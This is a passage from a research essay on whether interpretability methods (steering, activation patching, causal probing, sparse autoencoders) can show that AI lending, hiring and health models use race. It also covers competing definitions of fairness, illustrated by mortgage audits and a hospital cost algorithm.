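A large push in any direction could also turn approvals into denials but not the reverse, if it interferes with the model's processing of the finances and the model denies applications whose finances look unclear. The most direct check is to push Black-name approvals towards the White side. If they also become denials, the push probably does something other than add a penalty for being Black. Tripathy and Buckmann list this condition in their design but never clearly describe its result in the text.

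Their results for other models don't settle the matter. Qwen2.5-14B also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but steering flipped decisions most easily for applications with Black names, and it worked in later layers. Tripathy and Buckmann take this to mean that each model suppresses race in its own way. The results could also differ because some models are more sensitive to large pushes in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable flips. At the sensitive layers, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, so the model was no longer doing the task properly.

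The word "suppressed" also implies that race would have influenced the decision if nothing had blocked it. Tripathy and Buckmann think instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, blocked it. But the version of Gemma without this training approved every application, so it offers no evidence of an earlier bias. Gemma may have learned to offset a racial penalty or may never have learned to apply one to mortgages. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of instruction tuning remains unclear.

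*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes steering as identifying a "control handle", which doesn't show that the model itself uses the variable. This description fits the mortgage result, but without control vectors of equal length for comparison, we can't be sure how specific the handle is to race.

### Why equal outputs may not last

Tripathy and Buckmann's practical concern, which doesn't depend on all these details, is that an audit tests only one configuration. Lenders may rewrite the prompt, add information or train the model on their own records, and if race is still available in the middle layers, such a change could bring it into the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann show that adversarial changes to the prompt or the model can produce a racial gap. But someone trying to create a gap could probably do so with any attribute the model encodes, including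 the first letter of the surname, so it matters more whether ordinary changes would have the same effect.

There is good evidence that the influence can be present in ordinary operation. Adding realistic details about an employer was enough to produce gaps in hiring models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had passed Tripathy and Buckmann's name-based audit. They used 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They submitted each application as recorded, then again with the neighbourhood's income level and minority share replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar incomes relative to the area, and the applicant's own finances stayed the same.

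For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Its average gap over 15 combinations of state and group was 12 percentage points. A version of Llama trained further for finance averaged 8.8 points, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 4.1.

These gaps don't prove that a suppressed response to race had returned. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's racial composition as a percentage, and a model could react to that without inferring anything about the applicant. They also left out credit scores, which Tripathy and Buckmann had included. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a chat format that differed from the one in most of the models' training. Still, Llama treated neighbourhoods unequally even though it had treated names equally.

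Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Asking Qwen to comply with anti-discrimination law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8. In an earlier audit by Bowen and colleagues, however, where the applications explicitly stated race, a simple instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap. Public Citizen covers that audit in *study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*.

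Whether outputs are fair also depends on which outputs an auditor examines. Mistral-7B denied the two versions of each application at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among applications it denied in both versions, it cited "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 7.7% of their White-neighbourhood counterparts. An applicant can't easily correct or contest a reason that vague. In the name-based mortgage audit, Gemma had to answer with a single letter, so that audit could not have detected such a difference.

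All of this evidence of conditional influence comes from outputs. Agarwal and colleagues needed a different signal and a second kind of output, but not access to the models' internals.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing experiment is an edit of natural size. A researcher could move each White-name application's activation along the racial direction to the position of its Black-name twin, one layer at a time, and measure the change in the model's score. If the score doesn't change at any layer, the flips produced by edits forty times that size are probably artificial. If an edit at one layer changes the score more than changing the name does, something elsewhere in the model is offsetting the effect, which would be evidence of suppression.

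Researchers can also check whether their edits keep activations within the model's normal range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a larger Gemma 3 model rates its confidence in its own answers. They steered with factors of 2 and 5. They also swapped activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, with swaps between answers of the same confidence as a control. They report that their edits kept the activations within the model's natural distribution. For mortgages, the equivalent control would be to swap activations between two applicants whose names suggest the same race.

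Even modest steering factors can have side effects. Raj's factors were 2 or less, chosen to preserve the model's scores on three standard tests of ability. Accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell by an average of 10 percentage points, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. An auditor who steers a mortgage model should therefore check that it still responds sensibly to income and credit scores.

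Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require AI vendors to show that adding demographic differences at the critical layers doesn't systematically change outcomes. Such a rule would need to limit the size of the added difference, since almost any model would fail if the difference were large enough. A reasonable limit would be the largest difference that real applications produce.

Detecting conditional influence requires matched-pair audits across the configurations that lenders are likely to use, with different prompts, further training on ordinary loan records, and several signals of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended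 on the signal. Repeated audits would also help test whether examining internals is useful. Researchers could measure how sensitive several models are to natural-sized edits, train them on the same loan records, and see which develop a racial gap. If the internal measurements predicted the gaps better than the original audits did, regulators would have a good reason to ask for both.

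## Whether the experiment singles out the mechanism

The fifth premise is that the experiment singles out one mechanism. Even an edit of natural size that changes decisions on ordinary applications can leave it unclear how the model reached those decisions. A researcher validates an explanation by deriving a prediction from it and checking whether the prediction comes true, but identifying the mechanism also requires ruling out rival mechanisms that would have led to the same prediction.

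Suppose a researcher believes that a screening model infers each candidate's race and adds a bonus for Black candidates. The researcher predicts that moving everyone to the midpoint of the race direction will close the gap in interview rates, and it does. But the gap could also have closed if the model gave no such bonus and instead scored one credential, such as military service, higher on a Black candidate's résumé. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well an equivalence class. The evidence identifies a quantity if that quantity is the same under every explanation in the class. Here it identifies the edit's effect on the gap, which is the same under both explanations, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

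A new kind of experiment can distinguish mechanisms that earlier experiments could not. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, magnetised and unmagnetised iron filings look and weigh the same, and can be told apart only with a magnet. For the screening model, the researcher could delete military service from every résumé and check whether the racial gap remains.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions researchers must make before a patching result identifies a mechanism. The patched components must account for all the causal routes, the patch must not activate a normally dormant route, and the outcome measure must reflect the property of interest. The assumption about dormant routes can fail even when an activation consists of only two numbers.

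### A patch that opens a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change an output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation is (a, b), where a is 1 for applicants of one race and −1 for applicants of another. Later layers use only b, and the output equals b. On every real application, b is 0.

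Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, from an applicant with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0). Their positions along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so

new activation = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output moves from 0 to 1, even though the model does not use a. The difference in a only determines how far the patch moves the activation along v, and that movement also changes b. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses race, because the direction separates the two groups perfectly and copying one applicant's position to the other changes the decision. Other patches between the same two applicants have no effect.

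| What the auditor patches | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The risk is greatest when a computer searches for the direction that best changes the output, as in Nguyen and Tan's experiments on race, because the search can return a mixture like this one.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and that heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and had seemed to contribute little. It computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304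 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later.

They trained one direction inside this module, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, to carry the order of the two names. Then they patched between sentences that differed only in that order and measured how much of the correct name's lead in the model's scores disappeared. A loss of more than 100% means that the model, on average, scored the wrong name higher.

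| What they patched | Module in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the module, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that no later component reads, and patching the whole module strengthened the right answer slightly. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the module's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the three patches gave similar results, and the trained direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction they had separately calculated from what the later heads respond to.

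These comparisons are also a practical test for race directions. An auditor can remove the part of the direction that later components ignore, patch the whole activation, and check that the two groups still differ along the rest of the direction. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer than the modules because everything the model has computed at a position passes through it.

### Whether it is an illusion

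Makelov and colleagues call this result an interpretability illusion, but they acknowledge another way to describe it. In the example, let u = b + a and w = b − a, so the output is (u + w)/2. For one applicant (u, w) is (1, −1), and for the other it is (−1, 1). In these terms, the model has two internal quantities that both track race and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. The patch changes u but not w, so their effects no longer cancel.

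The same network can be described as ignoring race or as using race twice, in opposite directions, and patching at this layer cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that such directions exist in every module between two components that communicate. For a particular model, it would help to know whether any other component computes or reads u without w, because race could then affect the output through that component.

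In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. Their main objection is that directions that Makelov and colleagues accept can also fail the test. In a toy network from the original paper, an input x produces the three numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as carrying the signal. Patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the third number's direction also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing this part leaves only a fifth of the effect, with an output of 1.8, so the direction fails the test.

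Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the module made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so patching one matters if it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

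The reply shows that a large drop after removing the disconnected part is a reason for more tests but doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. This doesn't help the auditor in the two-number example, where b is always 0 on real applications. The patch shows that somebody could change decisions by intervening at this place in the network, but it doesn't show that applicants' race changes them.

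### Edits that miss part of their target or hit something else

An edit can also give misleading results if it leaves some of the attribute behind or changes other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an edit complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both by training separate probes on data that the editing method never used and applying them before and after the edit.

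The experiment edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb should agree with "boy". The edit was meant to leave the grammatical number of the nearby noun, "keys", unchanged. The scores below are for BERT's final layer, and a perfect score is 1.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the opposite value, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 |
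| Insert the opposite value, best nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Remove the property by repeated probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Remove the property by a second linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Elazar and colleagues used the repeated-probing method to delete grammatical properties. The linear insertion in the first row uses the same probes, but it pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of projecting the property out. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear insertion scored best in the first nine layers and linear insertion in the last three.

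Canby and colleagues suspect that removal scores badly because no real input would produce the resulting activations. English has no sentence whose subject lacks a number, so the probes had no examples of such activations, which may partly explain the low scores. Race edits face the same difficulty. Patching gives a candidate a position along the race direction that the model computed for another candidate, but the model may not compute a midpoint between two groups for any real candidate.

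Incomplete removal and unselective removal cause opposite errors. If an auditor removes race incompletely and decisions stay the same, the model may still be using what remains. This can happen even with LEACE, which guarantees only that race can't be recovered linearly. If the auditor removes race unselectively and decisions change, the cause may be damage to something else, such as the representation of the candidate's university.

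Better methods may reduce the trade-off. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that achieved perfect completeness in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a much smaller Pythia model. Its combined scores were higher than those of older methods on most tests. Both studies concern grammar, where researchers can list the possible values and build sentences that vary one property at a time. It is much harder to say which other properties should stay unchanged when researchers edit a model's representation of race or class.

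### Features that depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionary without anyone naming a concept in advance. If this avoided these choices, the claim that a model "has a race feature" would depend only on the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries contain a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

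Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, so they captured information it had missed. Lin and Liu put the share of such entries at about a third. Other entries overlapped with what the smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the entries themselves, and many split into parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into scientists, Germany and famous people.

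Larger dictionaries also tend to merge concepts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A large one may have nine, one for each combination, because training rewards using few entries at a time and a blue square then takes one entry instead of two. Similarly, a small dictionary might have separate entries for Black people and for women, while a larger one has an entry for Black women and another for Black men. An auditor who searched the larger dictionary for a single entry for race would find none, and deleting the entry for Black men would leave the model's treatment of Black women unchanged.

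Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In a fairness audit, then, finding or not finding a race feature in one dictionary is weak evidence about the model. A larger dictionary might have revealed a race feature in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model, but it might also have divided race among many narrower entries.

### Many circuits and algorithms for one behaviour

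In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the field's usual tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible circuit as a network of its own.

Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each allowed an average of about 536 interpretations of what its neurons compute, for a total of 45,543. The second test was whether, for two candidate algorithms, swapping activations between inputs at some place in the network had the same effect as swapping the values of the algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

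The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

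Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, so they may leave less room for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think that anyone who relies on it should demonstrate it. In a dispute over a hiring model, several circuits might perfectly reproduce its decisions on the test résumés, some with a component that tracks race and some without. The vendor could present a circuit without that component, and a critic could present one with it. The vendor's circuit would show that race isn't needed to produce those decisions, but the full model may use it anyway.

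Researchers have even more freedom if they can translate activations into an algorithm's variables in any way they like. A researcher might propose that a model first works out the applicant's race and then lowers the score. To test this, the researcher looks for a translation, called an alignment map, under which swapping the supposed race variable between applicants changes the output as the proposal predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still produce every output.

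A sufficiently flexible map can recover the whole input from an activation, calculate whatever the proposed algorithm requires, and output a new activation that leads to the right answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the task with Mary and John. When they used flexible maps, language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of the test swaps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

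Restricting researchers to linear maps therefore makes the test meaningful, but a linear search may miss an attribute that the model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanation involving race fits the untrained copy equally well, the fit is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

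### Components that compensate

Deleting a component requires no map or dictionary, but other components may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds imperfect, noisy compensation in many later layers of several models.

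Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the component that compensates for a deleted one was already counteracting it before the deletion, rather than being a backup that switches on afterwards, which is another explanation. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the scores of candidates from one group, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the scores fall by 3. This correctly measures how much the scores depend on the first component, but understates its direct effect, which is 5 points. If the later component subtracted 5, deleting the first would not change the scores.

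Ahmad and colleagues changed a signal in steps instead of deleting it so that they could tell a backup from a counterweight. Four language models judged whether statements were true, and one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement. A backup would switch on only once the signal became weak enough, while a counterweight would change in proportion to the signal throughout.

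Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the change, and 52 of those counteracted it. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths of the change also predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may be different elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't involve a sensitive attribute. An auditor could still use the method on a component that tracks race. If deleting that component has no effect, changing it gradually can reveal whether later components are compensating.

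### How researchers report causal claims

Lin and Liu think that researchers should have to state assumptions like these openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. They audited 30 interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Depending on how strictly one applies the coding rules, 19 to 26 of the papers offered a validation measure as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required.

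The audit has serious limits. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field. The two coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could have missed a section in the main text. A smaller audit of ten papers gives better evidence that the sections are missing, because its one coder searched the main text. None of the ten had such a section, though six discussed some assumptions. The two coders in the larger audit also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.26 on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted validation for identification.

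Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They used Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual to compare what each method could establish with what the wording suggested. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. In a typical example, a paper reports finding "the circuit" for a behaviour when its patching experiment has shown only that one circuit can affect it.

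A language model did the main coding behind this figure, and seven models repeated it with moderate agreement. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. The coding scheme treats "encodes" as a strong claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can recover something. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that depended only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

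The useful part of Lin and Liu's proposal for fairness research is the requirement to explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Researchers who edit a model's representation of race could, for example, state that they assume the edit leaves class unchanged, report how far the model's estimates of income moved, and say which conclusions would still hold if the assumption is wrong. An opposing expert in court would probably ask for the same information.

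### Showing use and showing non-use

Many of these problems don't matter to a researcher who wants to show only that a model makes some use of race. One sound intervention is enough. If a natural-sized change to the race information, with suitable controls, changes decisions on real applications, the model uses race somewhere. Other circuits may exist, and there may be other ways to describe the one the researcher found, but the claim holds as long as race affects the decision under all of them.

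A researcher who tries thousands of directions will probably find one that flips the model's decisions, for the reasons Makelov and colleagues describe. The final test should therefore use applications that played no part in the search, and the researcher should report how many directions they tried.

Showing that a model does not use race is much harder, because the claim covers every route by which race could affect the output. An auditor who edits one direction and finds no effect hasn't ruled out another direction, a nonlinear pattern, a different layer, or a component that compensates for the edit. Lin and Liu similarly argue that an ablation may have no effect simply because the model spreads the information widely. Removing all race information from the activations would rule out every route, but it would also force the model to approve every racial group at the same rate.

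Testing outputs can support a more limited claim. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random from those a lender receives, swaps the names, and finds that no decision changes. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the swap would change fewer than about one decision in a thousand (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests). The result covers every internal route from the name to the decision, including undiscovered ones. But it still allows up to about 1,000 changed decisions in a million applications, and it applies only to this model, this prompt and this signal of race.

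Swapping names also leaves out proxies. A model that ignores names may rely on a college, a neighbourhood or a gap in employment that predicts race. The auditor can swap those as well, but no list of proxies is certain to be complete. Some proxies are also legitimate qualifications, so the auditor has to decide which ones the model may use before concluding that it doesn't use race. A vendor can therefore justify "we found no effect of names larger than this" far more easily than "our model does not consider race".

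### When the mechanism may not matter

An employer who wants a fairer screening tool might not care which mechanism an edit affects. If the edit shrinks the racial gap on new résumés, keeps the model's judgments of qualifications intact and causes no new disparities, the employer has a reason to use it. Wu and colleagues defend their search method partly by arguing that its explanations let researchers predict and control a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also consider this position reasonable, provided that researchers state what they want an explanation for.

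How precisely a researcher must identify what a model represents depends on the project's purpose. Finding a group of directions that encodes race may be enough to reduce a racial gap, even if those directions also encode class. But to show that the model penalised race and not class, the researcher has to separate the two. An employer could therefore have good reason to use an edit without good evidence of what had been wrong with the model.

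The practical argument is weakest where conditions change. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test supports wider conclusions only if we can rule out mechanisms that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Nguyen and Tan's edit reduced bias when applications were written one way, but made the model reject nearly everyone when they were written another way. An employer who doesn't know why an edit works can't tell in advance which changes will break it, so they have to test it again after each new prompt, model update or change in the applicant pool.

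Results for a group also don't explain a past decision about one person. If the original model rejected an applicant and the edited one recommends her, the employer knows that the edit reversed the decision. The model may have rejected her because of her race, but the edit may equally have changed how it weighed her class, college or military service.

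## Why a causal effect inside the model does not settle fairness

The sixth premise is that the effect is unfair. People who agree completely on how a model uses race can still disagree about this premise, because they define fairness differently. Some definitions also depend on how race affected people's records before the model received them, and the network contains no information about that.

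### Definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, even if the groups differ in needs or qualifications. Equalised odds takes into account who actually has the outcome the model predicts. If a model picks patients for extra care, it must pick the same share of each group's patients who need the care, and the same share of each group's patients who don't. Equality of opportunity is weaker and requires this only for patients who need the care.

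Such statistical rules can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger patients need care, and in both groups a model picks 80% of those who need it and 20% of those who don't. The model satisfies equalised odds, but 40 of the 50 older patients it picks need care (80%), compared with 16 of the 32 younger ones (50%). Researchers have proved that when groups differ in need, an imperfect model can't satisfy equalised odds and also make its selections and rejections equally reliable in every group.

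Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define fairness for one person at a time. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For someone with attribute a and record x, this means

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. Ŷ is the decision, and A←a′ means that the person's attribute had been a′, along with everything that the attribute causes.

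In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) examine the routes by which a protected attribute affects a decision. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark a variable as resolving if we accept the way the attribute influences it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley admissions case, the route from gender through choice of department is acceptable only if we count that choice as resolving.

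Both of these causal definitions require a diagram of society. In Kilbertus and colleagues' diagrams, the model comes last. Arrows lead from its inputs to the model, and none lead out of it. A complete explanation of the network would describe only this last step, not how race affected the inputs. Statistics can't always determine that either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different diagrams can produce identical data, with unresolved discrimination in one and none in the other.

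### Two patients with the same need

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients who score at least 7. Two patients each have a need of 8, but the health system has spent less on the Black patient because of poorer access to care. One model uses past spending as the score. An adjusted model adds 2 points to that score for Black patients.

| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 8 | 8 |
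| Past spending | 8 | 6 |
| Score from the spending-only model | 8 | 6 |
| Score from the adjusted model | 8 | 8 |

The spending-only model has no mechanism for race, and it admits only the White patient, although the other patient is equally sick. The adjusted model uses race and admits both. An auditor who judged fairness only by whether a model has a mechanism for race would approve the first model and reject the second, even though only the second treats equally sick patients equally.

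Suppose that spending always equals need for White patients and need minus 2 for Black patients, and that race has no effect on need. To test counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues infer the person's unobserved circumstances from the record, change the attribute (here, race), and recompute everything that depends on it. A Black patient with spending of 6 must have a need of 8, so had this patient been White, spending would have been 8.

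An experiment on the network asks a different question. It changes the model's information about race but leaves the spending record at 6.

| What changes for the Black patient | Spending-only model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Race inside the network, with spending still 6 | Refused before and after | Admitted before, refused after |
| Race in society, so that spending becomes 8 | Refused before, admitted after | Admitted before and after |

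The two tests disagree about both models. The adjusted model is counterfactually fair because it uses race. Its score for Black patients is (need − 2) + 2, which equals need. In an earlier example, both of the effects that cancelled were inside the network. Here, the health system causes the reduction of 2 and the model adds 2 back, so someone who examines only the network sees the addition but not the reduction it offsets.

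Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. A linear model that also receives race can subtract the effect of race on colour and base prices only on aggression.

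Kilbertus and colleagues build such corrections deliberately. Suppose each unit of a proxy P, such as neighbourhood, raises a feature X by β. A score of λ(X − βP) doesn't depend on P overall, because the direct effect of P cancels its effect through X. A researcher who found that direct effect inside the model might report it as discrimination by neighbourhood, although it corrects for neighbourhood's influence on X.

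All this relies on knowing what a patient's record would have been had the patient been White, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that question has no clear meaning. Even if it does, when race affects need, strict counterfactual fairness would give less help to the people harmed most. If poverty and segregation make Black patients sicker, part of their illness would be absent in the imagined world where they are White, and a strictly counterfactually fair model would have to ignore that part. We can avoid this by treating need as a resolving variable, but that is a moral decision about what the programme is for.

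### A real programme that predicted costs

The spending-only model simplifies a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. US health systems used the algorithm to find patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It used insurance claims, age and sex, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs qualified automatically.

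At that threshold, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when matched on the specific conditions. So even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated how sick Black patients were.

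Examining the algorithm's internals could not have revealed this. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results that the algorithm did not predict. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the screener, which scores people, from the trainer, which builds the screener to predict a chosen outcome. Mechanistic interpretability studies the screener, but in the hospital case the bias came from the trainer, because the chosen outcome was costs. A model trained to predict illness instead could help Black patients without using race.

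Sometimes the bias is in the input data, and race may then help a model correct for it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm that receives race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. A researcher who erased race from such an algorithm would bring the teachers' bias back into its predictions.

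### Networks trained for equal selection rates

Networks may learn to make such adjustments even if the input doesn't include anyone's group when they make decisions. Developers can train a network for demographic parity by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups' selection rates. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that this training makes the network represent the groups more distinctly.

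They trained networks to recognise one attribute in photographs of faces, such as smiling, while penalising unequal rates between groups defined by another attribute, such as sex. For each of 72 pairs of attributes, they tried twelve strengths of the penalty and trained a linear probe on each network's last layer. In 71 of the pairs, the probe tended to identify the group more accurately as the penalty increased. For networks predicting which faces carried the label "attractive", the probe identified sex with up to 98% accuracy.

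If a label is more common in one group than another, the most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to set a different threshold for each group. To do this, a network that isn't told anyone's sex must infer it from the photograph.

To test whether the networks were behaving this way, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, f for the label and g for the group, and combined them:

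F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this rule matched the decisions of a network trained for parity about as well as a retrained copy did. For the fairest networks in the "attractive" task, replacing each person's g with a typical value for the other group changed about 30% of decisions, whereas retraining from a different random start changed about 7%.

The replacement took place in the imitation, so it shows only that the original network behaved *as if* it adjusted for sex. Showing that it contained such a step would require patching the original network itself. Lohaus and colleagues also caution that other training methods may behave differently, and they don't expect the same result from methods that remove group information from the representation.

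If the inference is right, these networks come closer to demographic parity by treating men and women differently. Someone who defines fairness as equal selection rates would therefore see a remedy in an internal adjustment that someone who defines it as equal treatment would consider unfair.

### Keeping recognition and removing stereotypes

A developer may want a model to recognise race and gender without drawing stereotyped conclusions from them. Shan and Mueller (*Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, 2025) tested whether recognition can be separated from stereotyping in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to assign a race or gender to 400 names, which they counted as legitimate recognition, and to 41 professions, which they counted as stereotyping. They then removed the sparse autoencoder features with the largest estimated effects on the answers about names.

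For gender, the edit reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy on names. For race, it reduced stereotyping by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. So at least part of the stereotyping can be removed without destroying recognition. But the result depended heavily on the method used to choose the features, and one method increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%. Even the successful edit for race made the model's answers more even for engineers and cashiers but less even for janitors and carpenters.

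Shan and Mueller measure stereotyping by how far the model's answers are from a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. For race, the reference is equal shares, so a perfect model would assign each profession to Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people a quarter of the time. In a separate task about the education that jobs require, the reference comes from US labour statistics. If the reference for race had also come from labour statistics, an edit that made the answers more equal could have counted as increasing bias. The experiment measures how an edit changes the answers, but whether that change counts as an improvement depends on the reference the researchers chose.

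### When a model represents race less

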